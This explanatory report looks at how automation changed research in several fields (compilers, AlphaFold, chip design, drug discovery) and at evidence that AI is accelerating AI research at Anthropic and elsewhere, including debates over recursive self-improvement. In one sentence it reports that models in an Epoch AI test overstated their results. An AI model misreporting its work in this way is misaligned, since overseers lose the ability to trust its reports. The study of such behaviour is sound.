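Compilers also had benefits that this sum leaves out. Programmers no longer had to keep track of machine instructions, so they could attempt programs that would have been impractical before, and scientists could write their own programs. The same program could also run on different machines. Demand for programmers grew, even though compilers now did much of their old job. Nobody can say how much faster software as a whole improved as a result, because there is no good unit for measuring it and no record of what would have happened without compilers.

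Automatic differentiation did something similar for neural networks. Training a network requires calculating how a small change in each parameter would affect the network's error. For example, a model with a single parameter, w, might multiply its input by w. If w is 2 and the input is 3, the model outputs 6. If the right answer is 5, its squared error is 1. Raising w to 2.01 would raise the squared error to about 1.06, so the error grows roughly six times as fast as w. This rate is the gradient, and because it is positive, training lowers w.

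A large network has billions of parameters, and finding their gradients by nudging them one at a time would take billions of runs. With the chain rule of calculus, a computer can work backwards through the calculation, one operation at a time, and get every gradient with a few times the computation of a single run. Researchers knew this method long before they had software to apply it automatically. Until then they derived the formulas by hand, and a mistake could easily go unnoticed because the network would still learn something.

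With Theano and later tools such as PyTorch, a researcher only has to write the network. The software stores the derivative rule for each basic operation, such as addition, and combines these rules for any network. A change that might have taken days of algebra now took a few lines of code. Each design needed about as much computation as before, but people could try many more designs.

Calculating derivatives by hand had held researchers back, and deep learning took off soon after software automated it. But it's hard to know how much the software contributed, because huge datasets and graphics chips arrived at about the same time. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* attributes the take-off to the combination of all three. Researchers shifted their effort to designing larger networks, collecting data and running experiments, and computing power came to limit them much more than calculus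 did.

### AlphaFold and the study of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment takes months or years and often costs more than $100,000. Researchers have to get cells to make the protein, then purify it and usually crystallise or freeze it before they can measure it. A large American programme that ran from 2000 to 2017 found the shapes of fewer than 3% of the proteins it selected.

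AlphaFold 2, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, often about as accurately as an experiment. In the half century before July 2021, researchers found about 130,000 structures by experiment. That month, they gained access to hundreds of thousands of predictions, and by 2022 the public database held over 200 million.

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found no noticeable fall after AlphaFold's release in the number of protein structures that laboratories solved, or in the number of papers about them in leading journals. One reason is that AlphaFold's predictions help with the experiments. X-ray measurements, for example, record only part of the information needed to reconstruct a protein's shape. Researchers can fill in the rest if they start from a similar structure, which can be a predicted one. After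 AlphaFold's release, they used this method much more often for proteins with no close relative among the known structures.

In Kellogg Insight's *What happens when AI transforms a specialized field overnight*, Hill calls this a common effect of automation, in which one task becomes so cheap that people can take on others that were previously out of reach. But Hill and Stein also point out that many of these scientists have permanent jobs and years of training in one kind of experiment, so they may simply prefer to keep doing it.

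In *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, Mohnen and Gans (2026) estimate that AlphaFold raised the number of experimental structures by 41% for proteins whose shape it predicts confidently from end to end. They compare proteins with good and poor predictions, while Hill and Stein looked at the total. The two results seem to conflict, but both could be right if experimenters moved from proteins with poor predictions to proteins with good ones.

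The increase came from further work on proteins whose structure had already been solved, which rose by 64%. Laboratories more often studied how these proteins change shape or bind to other molecules, questions that AlphaFold 2 largely left open. The number of proteins solved for the first time didn't rise, and those proteins tended to resemble known ones. Mohnen and Gans worry about the effect on future AI, because the next prediction systems will be trained on these experiments, and more data may improve them less if it all comes from familiar kinds of protein.

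Research effort clearly moved after AlphaFold, but other studies disagree about where. Innovation Growth Lab (2025) examined five million papers, patents and protein structures. According to Google DeepMind (2025), it found that researchers who use AlphaFold submit over 40% more new structures, and that these are more likely to be unlike known ones. This could be because better scientists were quicker to use AlphaFold. Hill and Stein cite a study of scientists' careers which found that the most productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt it. They also cite Qian (2026), which found that experimenters moved away from proteins that AlphaFold predicts well, the opposite of what Mohnen and Gans report. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, use evidence on the whole field to argue that AI can redirect research.

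There is better evidence that AlphaFold helped the basic research that uses these structures. Hill and Stein studied 570,000 well-documented proteins, only 8% of which had an experimental structure before AlphaFold. The predictions added little for these 8%, but for the other proteins they were often the first structure anyone had seen. Basic research on proteins without an experimental structure then grew by 15% to 40% relative to research on those with one. Some of this growth may be research that would otherwise have gone to the better-known proteins, but it suggests that the lack of structures had been limiting this research.

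Drug researchers haven't followed them so far. An early step in finding a drug is to test whether small molecules bind to a protein. In the first three years, Hill and Stein saw no increase in published tests of this kind on the newly predicted proteins. Their estimates are imprecise, and drug companies keep many of their results secret, so they may have missed an increase. It is also too soon to expect finished drugs. Google DeepMind reports that research linked to AlphaFold is twice as likely as typical work in the field to be cited in clinical articles. This may be an early sign of medical use, but the citations don't show that the research has led to treatments.

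Even with a protein's structure, a drug company still has to find out whether the protein matters in the disease, whether a compound is safe, and whether patients get better. Scannell expects AI to have a modest effect on drug discovery in the near term, because it helps most with chemistry, which is no longer the slow part, and can't easily learn which treatments work from laboratory models that predict this poorly. That forecast predates today's AI agents, which can help with many more steps but still have to wait for trial results.

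### More ideas than scientists can test

The same thing now seems to be happening on a smaller scale across science. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they spent most of that time on more research. But 44% said that in the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for about 41% of the scientists and shrunk for about 25%.

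A backlog grows easily when only one step speeds up. Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas a month and can test ten. If AI doubles the number of ideas, the laboratory has 120 untested ones after a year and has made no more discoveries than before. It gains only if it can tell which ideas are better and test those first. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says AI may be able to help with this choice, for example by scoring ideas for novelty and feasibility. But such a score is another test that may not predict the result. The survey didn't measure how good the waiting ideas were.

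Scientists also spend some of the saved time checking what the AI produced. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, almost 90% of the scientists who saved time spent over a tenth of it this way, and 46% spent over a quarter. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of that time checking is left with just over five. About half of the scientists also said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, although most thought it made research in their field more ambitious.

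How hard it is to check results depends on the field. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but to test a prediction about a protein's function, biologists have to make the protein and try it in living cells. The Stanford data scientist James Zou, who has built fully virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that real-world automation still covers only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Codreanu expects faster progress in fields where researchers can do everything on a computer. Even there, the cost of computing and a shortage of good data can hold research back.

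These results are self-reported. Codreanu and colleagues recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted keen users of AI, and many of the researchers behind the survey work for Google, which sells AI. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied how scientists actually use AI, though only among 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages about research. This fits Codreanu's survey fairly well, since reading and writing seldom limit a field that is waiting for its experiments. The scientists asked for a clarification, check or correction after about a third of their requests. Still, 98% of those who answered a survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

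### Why some fields sped up and others didn't

| What people automated | Did it hold up the whole? | How could people test the final result? | What happened to the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug chemistry and screening | Mostly not | In trials on patients, over years | Fewer drugs per dollar until about 2010 |
| Chip design | It would have, as chips grew | Mostly by simulation, then by making the chip | Same pace, with much larger designs |
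| Machine instructions and gradients | Yes | By running the program | Larger programs and many more designs |
| Protein structures | Yes for some basic research, not for drugs | By experiment, and for drugs in trials | More work on neglected proteins, no visible change yet in early drug research |

The clearest difference between the four cases is whether the automated step was holding up the rest of the work. Deriving gradients was a small part of building a neural network, but nobody could train a new design without them. Drug companies already had more compounds than they could sensibly try on patients, so making more helped little. The size of the saving on one step is a poor guide to the overall benefit. DNA sequencing improved more than any other step in these cases, but new drugs kept getting more expensive.

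How quickly people could find out whether the final product worked also mattered. Programmers can run a program within minutes of compiling it, so they notice a bad idea before they have put much work into it. Drug companies had to put their extra candidates through tests that were poor predictors of patients' results, and then pay for the failures. Jones similarly suggests that extremely capable AI could multiply the rate of progress in fields where thinking is nearly all of the work, such as pure mathematics or software design. The gain may be modest in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are a large share of the work.

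The history of chip design suggests that automating several connected steps helps more than automating one step very well. Engineers automated simulation, layout and the translation of written descriptions into circuits, each of which would otherwise have become the slowest step. Manufacturing still limited how fast chips could improve, and designers used their new productivity to fill the space that manufacturing made available on each chip.

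Success can also change what researchers work on next. Better chips and programming tools created uses for larger chips and programs, so companies could afford to spend more on them. A successful drug made the next one in the same field less valuable, so companies moved on to harder diseases. Part of the fall in drug productivity is therefore unrelated to how well automation worked, but four cases are too few to tell how much of the fall came from this shift and how much from poor tests.

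## What automated AI research has shown so far

AI companies have automated much of their own research only since about 2025, so their record is far shorter than that of drug discovery or chip design, and they keep most of it secret. The best outside account so far came in November 2026, when METR published what it learned from 11 weeks of access to Anthropic.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

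Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the estimate. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, but did not try the unreleased models themselves. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

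In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks like those in benchmarks. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

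Most of the evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a reader who redrew METR's graph, puts the new trend at about 29 points a year, so the old trend must have been about 15.

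The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried different assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. It also suggested that other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which could make the lower figure misleading. The published data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

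METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%. That figure is a judgement rather than a measurement. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

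Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

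There are still some reasons to trust METR's judgement. Its staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so they were not trying to confirm an existing view. METR had also criticised Anthropic before. In May 2026, it found that a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little evidence about the risk from automated research, partly because the sample was small and the questions were crude (METR, 2026). Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

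Because of its November findings, METR also questioned Anthropic's more recent public statements. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic had said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. In an unpublished version, it gave a central estimate just under twofold and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

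### Other explanations for the faster pace

A single jump can look like a faster trend. Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, in 2026. A one-time jump at Mythos, with no lasting change in pace, could explain the scores of Anthropic's public models alone. That explanation is hard to believe because the scores of the unreleased models kept rising quickly afterwards. But dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well, which would mean that progress did accelerate, but by a factor of less than 1.9.

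In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist accepts that the pace has increased but doubts that AI research agents explain it. The field's pace doubled when reasoning models arrived in 2024, but almost all of that acceleration happened at OpenAI, and nobody credited it to coding agents. The pace of Anthropic's models did not roughly double until late 2025. So Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning about a year later.

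This explanation fits METR's view that other factors mattered a great deal in late 2025. The two accounts disagree about what has kept the pace high since then, and METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted. Future models should help show which account is right. Anthropic's pace should stay near the new level or fall back if the company made a one-time gain from a better training method, but rise again if AI is doing more and more of the research. A second acceleration at OpenAI, which has already had its gain from reasoning models, would be especially hard to explain without crediting AI.

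### Cotra's inference, one assumption at a time

If AI really did double the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra put the required labour uplift at four to nine times, and at about ten after allowing for ideas that have become harder to find. The calculation takes two steps:

software speed-up = 1 + (g − 1) / s

labour uplift = (software speed-up)^(1/w)

Here g is the acceleration of overall progress, s is the share of earlier progress that came from better software, and w is the weight of labour in software research, with experiment compute making up the rest. The first step assumes that training compute kept growing at the same rate, so all of the extra progress came from software. Cotra initially estimated a software speed-up of 2.5 to 3, which corresponds to an s between two thirds and one half. Cotra then widened the range to 2 to 3 because of doubts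 about METR's figure and AI's share in it.

The table starts from an acceleration of two, with s and w both at one half, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Software speed-up | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 times | 9 times |
| Software supplied two thirds of earlier progress | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
| Software supplied one third of earlier progress | 4 times | 16 times |
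| AI caused only 80% of the acceleration | 2.6 times | 6.8 times |
| The acceleration was 1.4 | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| The acceleration was 3 | 5 times | 25 times |
| Labour has a weight of two thirds | 3 times | 5.2 times |
| Labour has a weight of one third | 3 times | 27 times |

All of these rows assume that extra labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments, though at a worsening rate (σ = 1, in the terms used for bottlenecks). If σ is 0.5 and labour and experiments start out equally important, no amount of labour can more than double research effort. An acceleration of 1.4 would then need nine times the labour, and AI alone could not cause a doubling.

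Davidson concludes that METR's result rules out the strongest bottleneck views, because progress sped up when labour accelerated but computing power did not. This holds if METR's central estimate is correct. Someone with independent reasons to believe in strong bottlenecks could instead take those reasons as evidence that the acceleration is closer to 1.4, or that AI caused less of it. Even if Davidson is right, chips could become the main limit a little later.

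The allowance for harder ideas depends on how long the faster pace has lasted. Suppose software used to double once a year and now doubles twice. The company's normal growth in staff and chips was enough to sustain the old pace, so AI has to cover only the extra progress. After six months, software is half a doubling ahead of where it would have been. If r is 1, sustaining the new pace then takes 41% more research effort, which requires twice the labour because effort rises only with the square root of labour. An uplift that started at four has to reach eight after six months and 16 after a year. If r is 2, it has to reach only 5.7 and then eight. Cotra's figure of ten is within this range, but a few months more or less could change the required uplift substantially.

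Anthropic staff reported the twelvefold uplift in informal polls in October, voting with emoji reactions on the company's internal chat. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The figure agrees with Cotra's, which is mildly encouraging, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers took about 20% longer with AI but thought it had made them faster.

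Repeating that experiment has become difficult. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt with more programmers and newer tools. Many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who gain most from AI are probably the least willing to give it up, so an experiment on the remaining volunteers would underestimate its benefit. Some participants also ran several agents at once, so the researchers could not tell how long any one task had taken.

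### What eight times as much code implies

Code is easier to count, and Anthropic's code per engineer has risen eightfold. But an estimate of researchers' productivity based on that rise has to account for programming being only part of the job, and for people changing how they spend their time when one part takes less work.

Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time on code and the other half on everything else, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. Suppose also that AI helps only with the code, that each line is worth as much as before, and that people divide their time sensibly. The answer could still depend on how well code can replace other work, which σ measures here as it did for labour and computing power. But in this case it makes surprisingly little difference:

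| σ between code and other work | How much faster coding became | Share of time now spent on code | Researcher's total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will write eight times as much only if coding has become extremely fast, which leaves most of their time for the rest of the job. If code is a good substitute, they spend more of their time coding, so a smaller gain in speed can explain the extra code. Either way, they get nearly three times as much done.

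The eightfold rise also counts against the strictest kind of bottleneck, in which every hour of thinking needs a fixed amount of code. In that case, even instant coding would only have doubled the code researchers could use, because it would have let them think for only twice as many hours.

Much of this code may be useless, since AI tends to write longer programs than people do. In METR's early-2025 experiment, programmers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code to a task when they could use AI. If half of Anthropic's new code is padding, the real increase is fourfold, and researchers' output has only doubled. If half of the remaining code serves projects that hardly matter, output has risen by a factor of 1.4.

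Padding probably doesn't explain most of the rise. At the end of 2025, output per engineer was already about 2.5 times its old level. If engineers were typing no more than before, AI was already writing at least 60% of the code. The later rise from 2.5 to eight times therefore came mostly from an increase in AI-written code, and padding could explain it only if newer models were far wordier than older ones.

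Code of little value is a more serious problem, and one of Anthropic's own examples shows why the value of code is hard to judge. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But Anthropic had not assigned anyone to spend four years on it, which suggests that the company did not consider it worth that much time, so its value lies somewhere between nothing and four years of an engineer's work.

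The estimated gain in output also depends on how much of their time researchers are assumed to have originally spent on code. Eight times as much code raises their output by a factor of about 1.7 if that share was a quarter, and 4.8 if it was three quarters.

Cotra's steps can also be worked forwards, from the uplift to individual researchers to the company's overall progress. With s and w at one half, an uplift of 2.8 makes software progress 1.7 times as fast and overall progress about 1.3 times as fast. An uplift of 12, the staff's own estimate, makes overall progress 2.2 times as fast. The code figures therefore fit the bottom of METR's range better than the middle. But they leave out any help with reading, planning and analysis, and they come from a period before Anthropic's best models of autumn 2026.

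### More trials and a queue for review

One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they try far more now that coding is faster. This is the familiar pattern of trial and revision, with a faster first step. Researchers may not learn as much from each trial as before. They presumably skipped the ideas they thought least promising, so the extra experiments may succeed less often.

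More output at one step has also created backlogs at the next. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and that staff now have far more ideas than the company can pursue. For example, if an engineer used to spend 10% of the week reviewing colleagues' code, reviewing eight times as much with the same care would take 80% of the week.

Anthropic has responded by automating part of the review. A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change, and the company estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. This is useful because good engineers had missed those bugs, but by that estimate about two thirds would still have got through. If people read less of the code and the AI reviewer misses most of the serious faults, some of the time saved at the start will be spent later on repairs.

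These queues are compatible with METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which Lorica (2026) describes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Review slows Anthropic down today, but the company can probably automate more of it, which it can't do for a shortage of chips. METR's analysis of the individual bottlenecks is redacted, so outsiders can't tell how well it supports the finding.

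### Tests of invention and judgement

AI has done less well on tests that require it to invent something. In October 2026, Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, in which two models tried to match a recent training method that people had invented and the models had not seen. Each model could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their reports.

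This failure is worrying for automated research because the task had a clear score and the models could run experiments, and AlphaEvolve succeeds under similar conditions. Fast trials and a good test evidently don't help much if none of the models' guesses is close to the right idea.

On the other hand, Epoch AI chose a method that had worked. Many human researchers were looking for improvements at the time, and most didn't find this one either. A fairer comparison would give the same question and budget to a group of experts who didn't know the answer. Two newer models also came closer, but their training data included the method, and they still didn't fully solve the task. As training data comes to include more recent research, Epoch AI will have to keep finding newer inventions for the test.

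In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out complete studies on two research questions that people had already answered but not yet published. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are a small sample, and the researchers may have preferred answers that resembled their own. Still, Anthropic describes a similar split between good engineering and poor research in its own models. It says they carry out a well-specified experiment at least as well as skilled people but are much weaker at choosing goals.

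METR found something similar in November, when it added longer and more open-ended tasks to its collection (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress on tasks that a computer can check continued along its exponential trend.

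Epoch AI had six models attempt 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It concluded that the models can't replace its staff yet.

Anthropic's best model chose a better next step than the researcher 64% of the time when tested only on moments when the researcher had gone wrong. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already good, and the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

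This evidence supports Drexler's expectation that AI would take over research task by task. People have handed over the coding and much of the experimenting but keep most of the choosing and judging. That division may not last. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that major new ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart. If so, AI could speed up research a great deal before it has good ideas of its own, and Epoch AI's test measured something that laboratories need fairly rarely.

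### Google DeepMind's steady pace

Google DeepMind, which has comparable access to computing power and AI agents, found no significant speed-up in its own progress, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above that trend, which the company credited to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

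AI may be contributing even if the pace is steady. Design software helped chips keep improving at their old pace but didn't speed them up, and AI may likewise be helping Google DeepMind keep up its pace as ideas get harder to find. That would also help explain why Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, later called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, in an interview that The News International reported on November 29.

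The two statements may conflict, or Google DeepMind may have changed its view as new models arrived. It is hard to tell which, because nobody outside the company has examined its data as METR examined Anthropic's.

The public scores don't show Google DeepMind falling behind. In October, Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch AI's index, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, but Google was closer to the lead than it had been since February. If Anthropic's research had been running twice as fast as Google DeepMind's for a year, the gap between them should have grown. Google may have compensated by investing more in chips or by learning from others' discoveries, or the two laboratories' rates of research may be more alike than their reports suggest.

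### Whether the gains are compounding

Cotra argues that the acceleration could be self-reinforcing. If researchers can now do in a month what used to take a year, better models should soon let them do it in less, and extending the trend would lead to AI far beyond human ability within a year. This requires better models to keep adding labour quickly and the extra labour to more than offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, but METR's published evidence does not establish either condition.

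Davidson sees good evidence for the first, since a moderate rise in AI capability recently brought a large rise in useful research labour, larger than Davidson had expected. The evidence on difficulty is weaker. Some recent progress came from methods such as reinforcement learning, which made improvements easier to find for a while. This suggests that research effort may produce a little more progress than people thought. But if AI caused most of the acceleration, reinforcement learning caused less of it, so the same speed-up can't strongly support both conclusions.

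Davidson also warns that some algorithms work only at larger scales, so a laboratory that stopped adding computing power might be unable to use the next ones. The past year can't show how much this would matter, because Anthropic's training compute kept growing. For these reasons Davidson thinks an intelligence explosion has become moderately more likely but might still not happen. Davidson expects full automation of AI research to speed up progress by a factor of two to three even without an explosion.

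As far as nostalgebraist can tell from a small number of public models, Anthropic's progress since late 2025 has followed roughly a straight line, steeper than before but not bending upwards. If AI is responsible for the faster pace, its contribution must have been growing, because each improvement uses up some of the easier ideas. But it seems to have grown only about fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, and a strongly self-reinforcing loop should have produced an upward curve. A year of noisy scores can't rule out a gentle bend, and the fastest growth in AI's share of the work came only in 2026.

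### Measurements that would show more

Chan and colleagues warned in March 2026 that existing data were poorly suited to these questions. Most benchmarks test software engineering and leave out the choice of research ideas. A higher benchmark score also doesn't show how much faster people work, since they still have to fit the AI into their projects and check what it did. Because no single measurement is reliable, Chan and colleagues propose 14 that companies, governments and outside researchers could track together.

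Records of how researchers spend their time would be among the most useful data. In the calculation from Anthropic's code, researchers now spend 17%, 50% or 83% of their time on code, depending on how well code can replace other work. Those shares are so far apart that even a rough time diary could show which is closest. It could also show how much time researchers spend reviewing AI's work, which can't be measured by counting code.

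Some companies also already have data on how many researchers they employ and how they divide their computing power. Together with the share of spending that goes to chips and other capital rather than people, these figures would help show how far AI labour can replace experiments. If a laboratory had plenty of AI labour and kept buying chips as fast as it could, experiments would probably be the bottleneck. If it stopped hiring while its progress sped up, AI would be replacing people and not just helping them.

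Companies could also examine past decisions and failures to find out how many of AI's mistakes human reviewers missed. Chan and colleagues propose this mainly to measure how well people oversee AI, and they think it would take more effort than most of the other measurements. This analysis would also show how much of the apparent gain in speed is lost to rework. If errors became more common while people checked less of the code, an eightfold rise in output would look much less valuable.

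Randomized trials that compare people and AI would give the clearest evidence of cause and effect, but they are expensive, and Becker and colleagues' experience shows that they have become difficult to run. Staff surveys are much cheaper. METR recommends larger samples and more finely graded answers than Anthropic used in February. Asking the same questions every few months would at least show the direction of change.

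Chan and colleagues accept that companies won't want to publish all of this. They propose that governments collect the most sensitive figures in confidence and perhaps publish industry-wide totals. A total would hide any one company's methods but could still show whether progress had sped up at several laboratories or only at Anthropic. Nobody can make that comparison properly yet, because METR studied one company with one index, Google DeepMind studied itself with another, and scores on many of the benchmarks behind Anthropic's index are close to the maximum.

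## Whether evidence from other fields carries over to AI

While outsiders know so little about the laboratories, forecasts of automated AI research depend heavily on what happened in other fields. Carrying that history over to AI takes three premises:

1. The pattern holds across the fields that people have studied.
2. AI research belongs with those fields.
3. Automation doesn't take AI research outside the conditions in which people observed the pattern.

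A forecaster can be right about two of these and still make a wrong forecast. For example, an engineer may know from many tests that steel stretches in proportion to its load, and may be right that a particular beam is ordinary steel. But if the load is ten times heavier than any tested, the beam may bend permanently.

### Whether other fields agree with one another

The undated essay *Research Progress in AI is Continuous and Slowly Diminishing* argues that because every research field in history has reached diminishing returns, the chance of runaway self-improvement in AI is far below 0.01%.

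Even if every field agreed, the record couldn't support a chance as low as 0.01% that AI is an exception. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if n cases have all gone the same way, the chance that the next one differs is 1/(n + 2). Fifty fields without an exception would leave a chance of about 2%, and reaching 0.01% would take almost 10,000. The rule also requires the fields to be independent, which they aren't, because the research in all of them was done by human brains.

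Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, doubts that different fields follow the same pattern. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) lists cases in which progress follows very different curves. A chess program needs exponentially more computing power for steady gains in playing strength. Intel also spent exponentially more on research, but its chips improved faster than its spending grew. Evolution apparently didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from earlier apes to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky concludes that no single growth law covers these cases. He adds that counting how often each curve occurs doesn't help predict AI's curve, because AI's curve isn't drawn at random from such cases.

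The objection that evidence from other fields may not carry over to AI is strong for quantitative patterns. Ideas get harder to find in nearly every field, but r ranges from 0.14 for corn to 5 for computer chips, so the direction of this trend is much better established than its rate. The objection is weaker for patterns in how research is organized. Aircraft makers, drug companies and chip designers all divide up their work and revise it after tests, although their rates of progress have little in common.

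### Which fields AI research belongs with

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, about how to choose the right comparison. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* dates the main exchange to late 2008 and a live debate to June 2011. "Foom" is their word for an AI that suddenly becomes enormously powerful.

Hanson favoured what psychologists call the outside view, which means forecasting from similar past cases rather than from the details of the present one. For example, people predict more accurately when they will finish their Christmas shopping if they recall when they finished last year than if they imagine this year's trips in detail. For AI, Hanson's reference class (the past cases used for the forecast) was the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which greatly sped up growth. Yudkowsky's *The Weak Inside View*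 quotes the resulting forecast that the next transition would take a few years at most, after which the economy would have a doubling time of between a week and a month. At the time of the forecast, the world economy was doubling about every 15 years, so an outside view can predict rapid change. Hanson expected the growth to be spread across the economy. He put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning at under 1%, and thought Yudkowsky would put it at over 10%.

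Yudkowsky objected that everyone picks a different reference class. The inventor Ray Kurzweil compared AI with Moore's law, while an online commenter compared it with past beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which came true. Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis" and sees no way to decide between the choices. Outside views work for Christmas shopping because one year is much like the next, but AI may differ from the past cases more than those cases differ from one another. Four transitions are also very little evidence for a forecast as precise as "a week to a month".

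Hanson replied that the comparison rested on the features that matter to growth, not on surface likeness. He noted that how hard a hammer hits depends on its length and the mass of its head, but not its colour, and said economists had spent decades learning which features of a growing system matter. He wanted new theories shown to work on familiar cases before anyone applied them to strange ones. Yudkowsky answered that putting farming and self-improving AI in one category already assumes most of the conclusion. In his example, we can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it killed other people, or because we know what it does to nerves and muscles, but only the second kind of reasoning helps with a case unlike any before it.

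Events since 2008 haven't clearly favoured either method. Hanson guessed that computer emulations of human brains would arrive before directly programmed AI. In a later interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he still put human-level AI at least a century away, which now looks much too long. But no single system has suddenly left all the others behind, and several companies have models of similar ability.

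One way to resolve disagreements over which field to compare AI research with is to choose a comparison for each pattern separately, based on what causes it. AI researchers and drug researchers both run many trials because they can't predict from theory what will work. But drug trials take years because patients respond slowly, which has no equivalent in AI. Drug discovery is therefore a good guide to how much a poor test hinders AI research, but not to how long each round will take.

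### When the researchers themselves change

Even with the right comparison, a trend can break when its causes change, as the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976. For years, high inflation had gone with low unemployment, and governments hoped to get more jobs by accepting more inflation. But the relationship had held while the central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When it stopped, employers and workers came to expect rising prices, and the trade-off shifted.

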